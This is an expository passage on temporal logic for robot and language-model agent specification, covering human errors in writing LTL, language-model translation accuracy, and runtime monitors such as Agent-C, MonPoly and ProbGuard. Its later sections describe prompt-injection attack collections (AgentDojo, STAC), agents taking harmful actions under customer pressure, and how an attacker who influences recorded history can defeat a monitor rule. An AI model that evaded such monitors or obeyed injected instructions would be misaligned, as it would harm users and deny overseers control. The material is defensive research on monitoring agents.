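Better learning algorithms would not remove this difference, because it lies in what formulas and rewards can express. Suppose the robot can either take a gamble, which leads to the ward with probability 0.99 and to a crash otherwise, or keep trying a safe door that opens with probability *p* on each try. To maximise the probability of F ward, the robot should choose the safe door for every *p* above 0, since the door is certain to open eventually, and the gamble only if *p* is 0.

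No discounted reward gives this ranking for all values of *p*. The discounted value of trying the safe door changes continuously with *p*, including at 0, so if the gamble earns more when *p* is 0, it also earns more when *p* is very small. The same argument applies with a reward machine. A designer who knows *p* can get the right ranking by choosing a discount factor close enough to 1, but the reward is then right only for that environment.

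Conversely, a reward of −1 for every step before arrival expresses "reach the ward in as few steps as possible on average". No LTL formula can replace it, even if the robot maximises the probability that the formula is true. Arriving after one, two and three steps gives three different total rewards, but a formula has only two truth values, so at least two of these arrival times must count as equally good.

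### What a capable agent must know

An agent that learns a good policy for a wide enough range of goals must also learn a model of its environment, even if it is trained without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* by showing that one can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

The agent's abilities are defined with a small part of LTL. A basic goal requires a certain state or action now, next or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of basic goals, and its *depth* is the length of the list. A goal can also join several lists with "or". An agent is capable to depth *n* with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment must be finite, unchanging and fully visible, and the agent must be able to get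 from any state to any other. The courier meets this last condition only if it returns from the ward after each delivery and someone repairs it after a crash.

The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability *P* to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a courier with δ = 0.1 and goals up to depth 201, the error is at most 0.032 for the 0.90 chance that the short route leads to the ward, and at most 0.015 for the 0.02 chance of a crash. The second bound is smaller, but it still allows crash estimates from 0.005 to 0.035. Reducing it to 0.001 would require goals about 44,000 steps deep. Richens and colleagues suggest that engineers could use recovered models to check whether an agent's plans are safe, and rare accidents matter most for that purpose.

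The procedure offers the agent a series of bets. In each, the robot has to make 20 trips by the short route, returning to the pharmacy after every trip. Starting with one action commits it to reaching the ward on at most *k* of the 20 trips, and starting with another commits it to more than *k*. If the true probability is 0.90, "more than 17" succeeds with probability 0.68, so a perfect agent chooses it over "at most 17". When *k* is 18, "at most 18" succeeds with probability 0.61, so the agent switches to "at most". The procedure takes the first *k* at which the agent chooses "at most", subtracts one half and divides by the number of trips, which gives 17.5/20 = 0.875. More trips give a better estimate, and the robot never has to make them because we can tell from its first action which bet it prefers.

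The argument fails for agents that handle only goals about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so an observer could learn nothing about the probabilities from the agent's choices.

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave each agent between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience and queried it with goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because all of them failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still worked fairly well. However, the agents planned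 with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model. It is not evidence that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

### Which assumptions matter

The theorem requires competence at every goal up to a given depth, although the proof uses only a small set of them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. It proposes certifying only the parts of the world an agent demonstrably understands.

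Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average and allows policies that choose at random. If an agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 2 per cent on average, in bets on 10,000 attempts, his bound on the average error of the recovered probabilities is about 0.05. Assuming an average shortfall is more realistic, but the average error over all transitions can be small even when the error is large for the few that lead to a crash.

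An agent's choices still provide evidence when they are partly random, but the evidence is weaker. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet achieves at least half the best success rate, yet its choices provide no evidence. The paper also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. For example, the courier could choose between *r* successful trips in a row and a single failure. If each trip succeeds with probability 0.90, a perfect agent chooses the successes up to *r* = 21 and the failure from *r* = 22, which places the probability between 0.897 and 0.901.

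More surprisingly, Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment, or none of it. This works because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent can use its knowledge to pick the better bet with its first action, then move at random and still achieve the goal with the highest possible probability, perhaps without ever observing that it has done so. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if agents were penalised for taking too long. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states.

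Nayebi studies goals of that second kind and finds that good performance does not determine the hidden transition probabilities without further assumptions, because different hidden environments can produce the same observations. Good performance does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. The two results are compatible because they come from testing the agent on different things.

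An agent may also have to find out which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers cases like a junction that looks the same in two hospitals, where the robot must turn left in one and right in the other. The paper proves that an agent that does well enough in both must arrive at the junction with different memories. Those memories could simply record which hospital the agent is in, so the difference between them does not by itself yield a model of the environment. The nearby transition probabilities can be reconstructed from the agent's memory only if it also supports accurate predictions of how well each action would serve a range of test goals.

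All these results depend heavily on the variety of goals. For an agent that maximises a single reward, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much the agent's policy reveals about the environment to someone with no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. If the reward is a non-constant function of the state, an optimal deterministic policy contains log₂ *m* bits of this information per state, where *m* is the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that comes to about 46 bits, while a full model of such an environment can have 1,900 independent probabilities.

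## Whether the formula says what its author meant

A synthesis algorithm builds a policy for whatever formula the engineer enters, so a mistake in the formula becomes a mistake in the robot's behaviour. Model checking does not reliably catch such mistakes, because it checks the model against the formula and not against what the engineer meant. A more expressive logic is therefore useful only if people can read and write it correctly.

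### How often people get LTL wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

In a first round, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered questions about LTL, and the wrong answers suggested what people tend to misunderstand. The researchers then tested these suspicions on three more groups. Their error rates were:

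| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The sentences were short, such as "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row". All the researchers had seen LTL before, and most worked in formal methods. However, nobody was supposed to test their formulas with a checker, which might have exposed some of the errors. The students also all took the same course at one university.

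The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the courier, this turns G (request → F ward) into request → F ward, which covers only a request made at the first moment of the trace. If nobody has requested anything when the robot is switched on, the formula is already true, and the robot can ignore every later request.

Another error concerned events that should happen exactly once. If the courier must dispense a single dose, an engineer might write F (dispense ∧ X G ¬dispense). A robot that dispenses three doses satisfies this formula, because F only requires the part in parentheses to hold at some point, and it holds at the third dose. The correct version, ¬dispense U (dispense ∧ X G ¬dispense), also rules out earlier doses. Twelve of the 57 students made this error, and so did some of the researchers.

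### "Until" and "if"

Suppose the courier must stay out of an isolation room until a nurse gives permission, written as

¬isolation U permission.

In everyday English, a robot told to stay out until it has permission can obey by staying out forever if permission never comes. In LTL, φ U ψ also requires ψ to become true at some point. A robot that waits outside forever because no nurse comes therefore violates the formula, and a synthesis algorithm would report that no policy can guarantee the formula. An engineer who reads U as "while there is no permission" needs the weak until, W. About half of the 57 students and nine of the eleven who thought aloud confused the two operators.

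The formula φ U ψ allows φ to continue after ψ becomes true, though some participants also assumed that φ has to stop then. For example, a robot that must satisfy "flashing U ward" may keep flashing its light in the ward all night. To make it stop on arrival, the engineer has to write flashing U (ward ∧ ¬flashing).

A formula containing "if" can also be satisfied in a way its author didn't intend, as when the robot parked in the lift doorway. With both routes open, the courier fails G (blocked → F ward). But if the engineer forgets to label the blocked-corridor state "blocked", the checker reports that the formula is true, although the robot behaves exactly as before.

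A formula that is true only because its trigger never occurs is *vacuously* true. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examines this problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy could satisfy the courier's formula by never taking the short route.

A vacuity check tests for such cases by making the formula harder to satisfy. It replaces F ward with "false", which gives G (blocked → false), or "the corridor is never blocked". If the model satisfies this too, the original result is no evidence about deliveries. The check takes only one more run of the model checker, but an engineer still has to interpret the result, because some formulas should be vacuously true, such as "After a crash, the robot sounds an alarm" for a robot that never crashes. The check would also miss the mistake in the isolation-room formula, which has no unused part.

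### Judging a whole specification

Reading one formula correctly is easier than judging whether a specification rules out everything that could go wrong. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on the harder task, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some of these plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

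On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly. Answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the hospital, someone who reads F ward might likewise picture a robot arriving with the medicine and overlook one that arrives without it.

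Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Presenting the specification as indented English or a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English. The task was new to everyone, and practice might improve the results. Still, Siu and colleagues looked at 25 earlier papers that claimed formal specifications are easy for humans to interpret, and found none that had tested this on people other than the authors.

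### Patterns, structured English and example traces

One way to avoid mistakes is to reuse formulas that experts have already worked out. Matthew Dwyer and others sorted specifications from industry and research into recurring patterns, such as "*p* never happens" and "*p* is always followed by *q*". Claudio Menghi and others did the same for robot missions, using hundreds of requirements written in ordinary language. Their patterns separate meanings that English tends to blur. "Visit ward A and then ward B" could mean any of these:

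| Pattern | Formula | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sequenced visit | F (A ∧ F B) | An earlier visit to B, before A |
| Ordered visit | F (A ∧ F B) ∧ (¬B U A) | Several visits to A before B |
| Strict ordered visit | The ordered visit, with only one visit to A before B | Further visits after B |

Patterns prevent errors in combining operators, but an engineer can still choose the wrong pattern. A pattern's meaning can also change on finite traces, as that of GF ward does, and *LTLZinc* (2025) warns that such changes are hard to notice.

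NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English, with fixed fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. An engineer might enter "when request the courier shall within 600 seconds satisfy ward". FRET then generates the formula, including the "always" that people tend to forget. The timing field reminds the engineer to consider a deadline, but FRET cannot check whether 600 seconds is the right one.

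The author also has to know how the tool interprets each phrase. When Greenman and colleagues asked participants to express in a formula that a blue light "will turn on", they meant that it is on now or later. Some participants reasonably required it to change from off to on. A tool with fixed rules would always give the phrase the same meaning, which might not be the one the author intended.

Example traces can reveal such differences without the author having to read the formula. For the isolation room, a tool could show a robot that waits outside for ever because no nurse gives permission, and ask whether this is acceptable. "Yes" means the author wants W, and "no" means U. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) learns a specification by using questions that distinguish between candidate formulas.

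For STL, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example signals for a formula so that its author can compare them with what they intended and revise the formula. The researchers used it to formalise dangerous driving situations from an international standard, and found it useful even though they had a background in logic. Examples reveal only the mistakes they happen to illustrate, so a tool should include traces that only just satisfy or only just violate the formula.

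### Translation by language models

Language models now rarely make grammatical errors when they translate ordinary English into formulas, but getting the meaning right is harder. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck for checking agents built on language models. It reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct on one benchmark. PDDL describes a planning problem by its objects, starting state, goal and possible actions, so that planning software can search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

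Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower one is for GPT-4o without examples, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B after additional training on the task. The study also covered o1-mini and two smaller Gemma models. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent were grammatical and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but often the wrong problem. In the hospital, "the courier is in ward 3" is a solvable goal, but it leaves out the medicine.

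Zuo and colleagues score a translation by converting it and the reference answer into graphs of objects and facts. They add any facts the goal implies but doesn't state, then test whether the objects in the two graphs can be matched so that all the facts agree. A translation can therefore pass with different names or wording from the reference, as long as it describes the same problem.

The best newer models do much better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 of the benchmark's problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 79.7 per cent correctly at the first attempt, while the smaller Qwen3-Coder 30B managed only 15.2 per cent. In 58 of the 300 problems, the description contradicted the reference answer, and Sonnet solved 239 of the other 242. The survey's figures are out of date for the best models,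 at least on the benchmark's three simple domains (stacking blocks, moving balls and painting tiles).

For LTL, a program can compare a translation with the reference formula exactly. Two formulas mean the same if no trace satisfies one but not the other, which is a satisfiability question. F ward and ¬G ¬ward therefore count as the same answer. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which presents a translator with built-in grammar rules and repair steps, and *LTLGuard* (2026), which improves small language models in a similar way, both report a large gap between grammar and meaning:

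| Source | Target language | System | Well-formed | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | PDDL | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | LTL | Its own translator | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | LTL | Mistral-7B with added tools | 92.8% | 38.5% |

Simple automatic checks would not close this gap. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* test, 86.2 per cent of the outputs were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, so at least 58 per cent of all outputs passed these three checks but had the wrong meaning.

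Larger models are more accurate on LTL too, but not as accurate as Sonnet was on PDDL. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas and four English versions of each. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7 per cent of the sentences correctly without examples, and GPT-5.5 62.8 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested. A program generated the formulas at random, so many were probably stranger than any a hospital would need.

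The English also caused errors. Language models had paraphrased the original sentences, and after manual review the researchers had to rewrite 29.3 per cent of the paraphrases. Their corrections raised the average success rate by about nine percentage points.

When requirements are written in less formal English, the success of translation depends heavily on the requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements. The first-attempt success rate averaged about 75 per cent but ranged from 17 per cent for one requirement to 100 per cent for two others. Given five attempts, every model found a correct formula for 12 of the 15, though someone still has to recognise which of the five is correct.

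STL adds time windows and thresholds that a translator can get wrong. The benchmark in *ReasonSTL* (2026) also distinguishes a signal that is above a threshold from one that has just risen above it, the same distinction that caused trouble with the blue light.

Exact scoring is not always possible. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers ATL, where a correct answer may use different names for the agents and propositions, and comparing formulas can take a lot of computation. It counts exact matches and scores the rest with another language model, chosen because its judgments agreed best with those of humans.

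Language-model judges can be unreliable. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model critic with their own manual assessment of 24 PDDL translations. The two agreed on 13. The critic accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones.

In real use there is no reference answer, so a translator has to find its mistakes without one. Asking a language model to review its own translation can make the translation worse. In tests by Vaccarino and colleagues, self-review lowered Sonnet's PDDL score from 79.7 to 70.3 per cent, and across all their models and tasks it made 11.8 per cent of the correct translations wrong. Their alternative uses fixed checks, such as whether the number of objects matches the description, and accepts a revision only if it reduces the number of detected faults.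 This made only 1.3 per cent of the correct translations wrong, but it can miss a requirement that the translation leaves out.

Bayat and colleagues instead translate the formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before synthesis. This is sensible because the rules do not repeat the language model's misunderstanding. But participants in the capture-the-flag study judged specifications no more accurately in English than as formulas, so a user's confirmation is only weak evidence that the formula is right.

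### What the words refer to

Bayat and colleagues use placeholders such as "prop1" in place of real propositions, so their scores measure only whether a model gets the logical structure right. On a robot, someone also has to connect each proposition to sensor data. "Obstacle" might mean that a laser scanner detects something within half a metre. A scanner at ankle height can miss the top of an overhanging bed, and changing the temporal operators would not fix that.

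The formula can even hide the error. Suppose the robot must stop within a second of detecting an obstacle, which is written as G (obstacle → F[0,1] stopped). If the scanner misses a child, "obstacle" is false, so the implication is true and a monitor reports no violation. A vacuity check would not reveal the problem, because the scanner detects other obstacles, making "obstacle" true at other times.

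"Harm" is harder still, because no sensor measures it directly. An engineer might use the force of a collision instead. A robot that stays in the pharmacy all day then causes no "harm", even if a patient becomes seriously ill for lack of an antibiotic.

Temporal operators can also magnify small error rates. Suppose a location sensor takes ten readings per second, and each reading wrongly reports "ward" with probability 1 in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in ten minutes is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. A single false report satisfies F ward, so the monitor would record a delivery that never happened.

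The formula F G[0,5] ward, which requires the reading to last five seconds, practically eliminates these random errors. It does not help if the camera confuses ward 3 with ward 8 because their door signs look alike. The reading then stays wrong for as long as the robot stands at the door, and the formula is true even though the medicine is in the wrong ward.

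## Monitoring language-model agents against temporal rules

Connecting propositions to data is easier for agents that work through software than for robots. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy desk uses a language model to answer patients' messages. To open a prescription record or send out the courier, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "read record 17". Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result as text. Apart from its messages to patients, the agent affects the hospital only through these calls. A monitor can therefore read the agent's actions from a log of the calls, without relying on a camera that could confuse one ward with another.

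Model checking is poorly suited to language-model agents. AJPF can explore a BDI program because the program's state consists of lists of beliefs and goals. A language model's next action depends on the whole conversation so far, and a message of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can take 10³⁰ forms. Nobody knows how to merge the possible conversations into a compact set of states without losing something that affects the next action. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, most methods that check such an agent before it acts need a finite workflow fixed in advance. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) adds that organisations often buy language models as finished components, which the supplier updates on its own schedule. The buyer can, however, control the interface between the agent and its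 tools.

A monitor at that interface needs no model of the agent because it checks only each session's finite trace of named events.

### Rules about the past

A hospital might require that the agent never reads a record before the user has logged in. Past-time LTL expresses such rules with operators that look backwards:

| Formula | Reading | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| Y φ | previously φ | position *i* − 1 exists and φ is true there |
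| O φ | once φ | φ is true at some position *j* ≤ *i* |
| H φ | always so far φ | φ is true at every position *j* ≤ *i* |
| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ is true at some position *j* ≤ *i*, and φ at every position after *j* up to and including *i* |

The rule becomes G (read → O login). To check it, a monitor stores only the truth value of O login and updates it at each event. O login is true if the user logs in at that event or if O login was true at the previous one.

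This rule still allows the agent to read records after the user has logged out. G (read → (¬logout S login)) does not. The formula ¬logout S login is true now if the user logs in now, or if it was true at the previous event and the user does not log out now. In one short session, the two stored values change as follows:

| Event | O login | ¬logout S login | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| login | true | true | |
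| read | true | true | Both rules allow it |
| logout | true | false | |
| read | true | false | Only the first rule allows it |

The monitor stores one value for each past operator, and each update takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Exact verdicts on ordinary LTL formulas can take far longer.

Both rules are safety properties. To prevent a violation instead of reporting it, the monitor provisionally adds each proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if it would violate the rule. A single call can make several facts true at once, and Kekatos and colleagues warn that a monitor must treat these facts as one event. Otherwise, a rule about the previous call might refer to part of the current call.

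### The same user

Suppose Ann logs in and the agent reads Ben's prescription. This satisfies both rules, because the proposition "login" does not record who logged in. STL does not help either, since it compares signals with constants rather than comparing the names in two events.

First-order temporal logic gives events arguments and adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). The hospital can then write

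G ∀r (read(r) → ∃u (owner(r, u) ∧ O login(u))),

which means that whenever the agent reads a record, the record belongs to a user who has logged in. The monitor now stores a set of users. After Ann logs in, the set is {Ann}, so the agent may read Ann's records but not Ben's. With a fixed list of 1,000 patients, an engineer could use 1,000 separate login propositions instead, but the rule would not cover a patient who registered the next day.

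The added expressiveness requires more memory, because the set can grow throughout the session. Checking remains feasible, even though satisfiability for first-order logic is undecidable, because the monitor only looks up values that have already occurred.

### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules, and tests it on τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline while another language model plays the customer. One of the shop's rules requires the agent to identify the customer before looking up an order. As written in Agent-C's language, the rule also requires the order to belong to that customer. The trace may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database, assuming that no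 other program is changing the database at the same time.

For each proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules, the trace so far and the call into first-order logic. It then uses Z3, an automatic solver, to check whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. Because this is a satisfiability question, Z3 may not find an answer within its two-minute limit. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds that such a continuation exists, so it may reject a permitted call but does not accept a forbidden one.

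After a rejection, the language model has to produce a different call. Language models generate text piece by piece, choosing each piece from a probability distribution. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and make the rejected call less likely. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal the full distribution, so with these models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. For the small model Qwen3-8B, going back instead of prompting again raised the success rate on the shop tasks from 36.5 to 42.1 per cent.

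The results for the 115 shop tasks include two other safeguards. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call, and AgentSpec applies hand-written rules with triggers and conditions.

| Agent | Followed all rules | Completed the task within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
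| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

On the 50 airline tasks, Agent-C raised success from 38.0 to 42.8 per cent for GPT-5 and from 42.0 to 43.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-32B succeeded slightly more often with AgentSpec (38.7 per cent) than with Agent-C (35.8 per cent). The researchers also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful actions in 29 per cent of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

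The design guarantees 100 per cent compliance with the rules, so the success rates are more informative. The guarantee covers only the formulas, which can leave out parts of the shop's written policy. For example, the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The printed formula checks whether the refund goes to a gift card, but not whether the customer already has it.

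### Replaying recorded attacks

Agent-C's rules were written for one shop and one airline. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined how well a few general rules would work. They replayed recorded tool calls from two collections of attacks through MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time windows, and ran no agents themselves. In AgentDojo, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 sequences of calls that look harmless individually but do damage together.

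Their five rules have the same form, such as G ∀a (delete(a) → O approved(a)). Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

- deleting something
- switching off a protection
- paying money
- sending data out
- changing a device or its settings.

The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC sequences and 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, which is too many for automatic blocking. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for human review.

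The temporal part of the rules had almost no effect on these figures. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything afterwards, so O approved(a) is always false and the rules flag every risky action, just as a list of keywords would. Approvals are common where a user takes part in the conversation. In recordings from τ-bench, 52.5 per cent of sessions contain an approval before the agent changes anything.

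Checking data values helped more. In two of the banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. One payment goes to a known supplier and the other to an attacker, so only the payee distinguishes the runs. A rule that flags a payment only if the payee does not appear in earlier account data reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless banking runs (44 to 24 per cent), while detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. That sample is small, but across all the language models in the collection, the rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs and added none.

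The rule is reliable only if the history it refers to is trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues found that an attacker who could influence the recorded history could defeat the simple version of the rule in most cases. A stricter definition of a known payee stopped the attacks they tested without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

Neither collection has timestamps, so the researchers could test time windows only on logs they wrote themselves. One rule allows an agent to export data only if someone has consented in the past 24 hours. MonPoly correctly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. These tests show that the logic can express time limits, but not how often agents break them in practice. In about 29 per cent of the STAC cases, the harm depends on what a text means, which rules about the order of calls cannot detect.

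### Predicting a violation

A monitor for past-time rules reacts only when a call would break a rule, which can be too late. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it is at the front door after nine and a half minutes, it may not be able to get back in time.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene earlier by predicting violations. An engineer describes each state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard then learns a Markov chain from recorded runs by counting how often each state follows another. It adds 1 to the count of every possible transition so that those missing from the recordings don't get a probability of zero. If a state has three possible successors and none of the 20 recorded transitions from it led to the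 dangerous one, the estimated probability of that transition is 1/23, or about 0.04.

During a run, the monitor uses PRISM's answer to the query P=? [G ¬unsafe] for the current state. If the probability of staying safe is below a threshold θ, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. In tests on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
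|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. The warning seems a better compromise, though one run in seven is still unsafe.

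Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator. With θ = 0.3, it predicted every violation 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance and raised no false alarms on safe drives. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the longer warning is of little use.

The predictions depend on the learned chain. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task or driving scenario. They calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. This guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the recorded facts. Suppose that in half of the visits to some state, the earlier conversation has distracted the agent, and an accident follows with probability 0.4. In the other half, no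 accident follows. The chain merges the two cases and predicts a 0.8 chance of staying safe. With θ = 0.7, the monitor never intervenes, although the true probability in the first case is only 0.6. More runs would not correct this error, but recording a fact that separates the two cases would.

### Duties that stay open

No monitor can refute a liveness property while a session is running. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns finite-trace LTL formulas into automata that give one of four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far and violated so far. For "every question eventually gets an answer", written G (question → F answer), an unanswered question gives the verdict "violated so far", and an answer changes it to "satisfied so far". The paper's monitor blocks an action only if the violation is permanent,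 and this formula is never permanently violated during the session. The verdict becomes final only when the session ends, which is too late to help a patient whose question went unanswered.

Agent-C can also express duties of this kind, such as closing every file that the agent opens. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the file stays open. A deadline such as "within ten tool calls" turns the duty into a safety property. After nine calls without an answer, the monitor can block everything except an answer, but it cannot make the language model write one.

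### Blocked actions and finished tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on τ-bench. A safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The same language model that chose the actions also checked them, using a prompt that contained the rules, so the safeguard was not a formal monitor. An audit program later searched the logs for violations.

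| Model and tasks | Safe success, no checks | Unsafe success, no checks | Safe success, with checks | Unsafe success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 28.0% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Rates of safe success were no higher without the checks, so the checks did not cause the low rates. The 94 per cent figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. The agent still completed 20.9 per cent of those tasks with at least one violation, so the checks missed violations that the audit found. The agents rarely recovered after a rejection, with recovery rates ranging from almost zero to 21 per cent. The planning and checking steps at least doubled the amount of text that the language models processed.

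The survey rates the certainty of this finding "Very Low", its lowest rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. It also notes that the finding comes from a single study that needs independent replication. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are already very different. With Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either of these models, Agent-C raised the share of shop tasks completed within the rules from 11.3 to 42.1 per cent. The two studies used different models and defined violations differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to formal checking.
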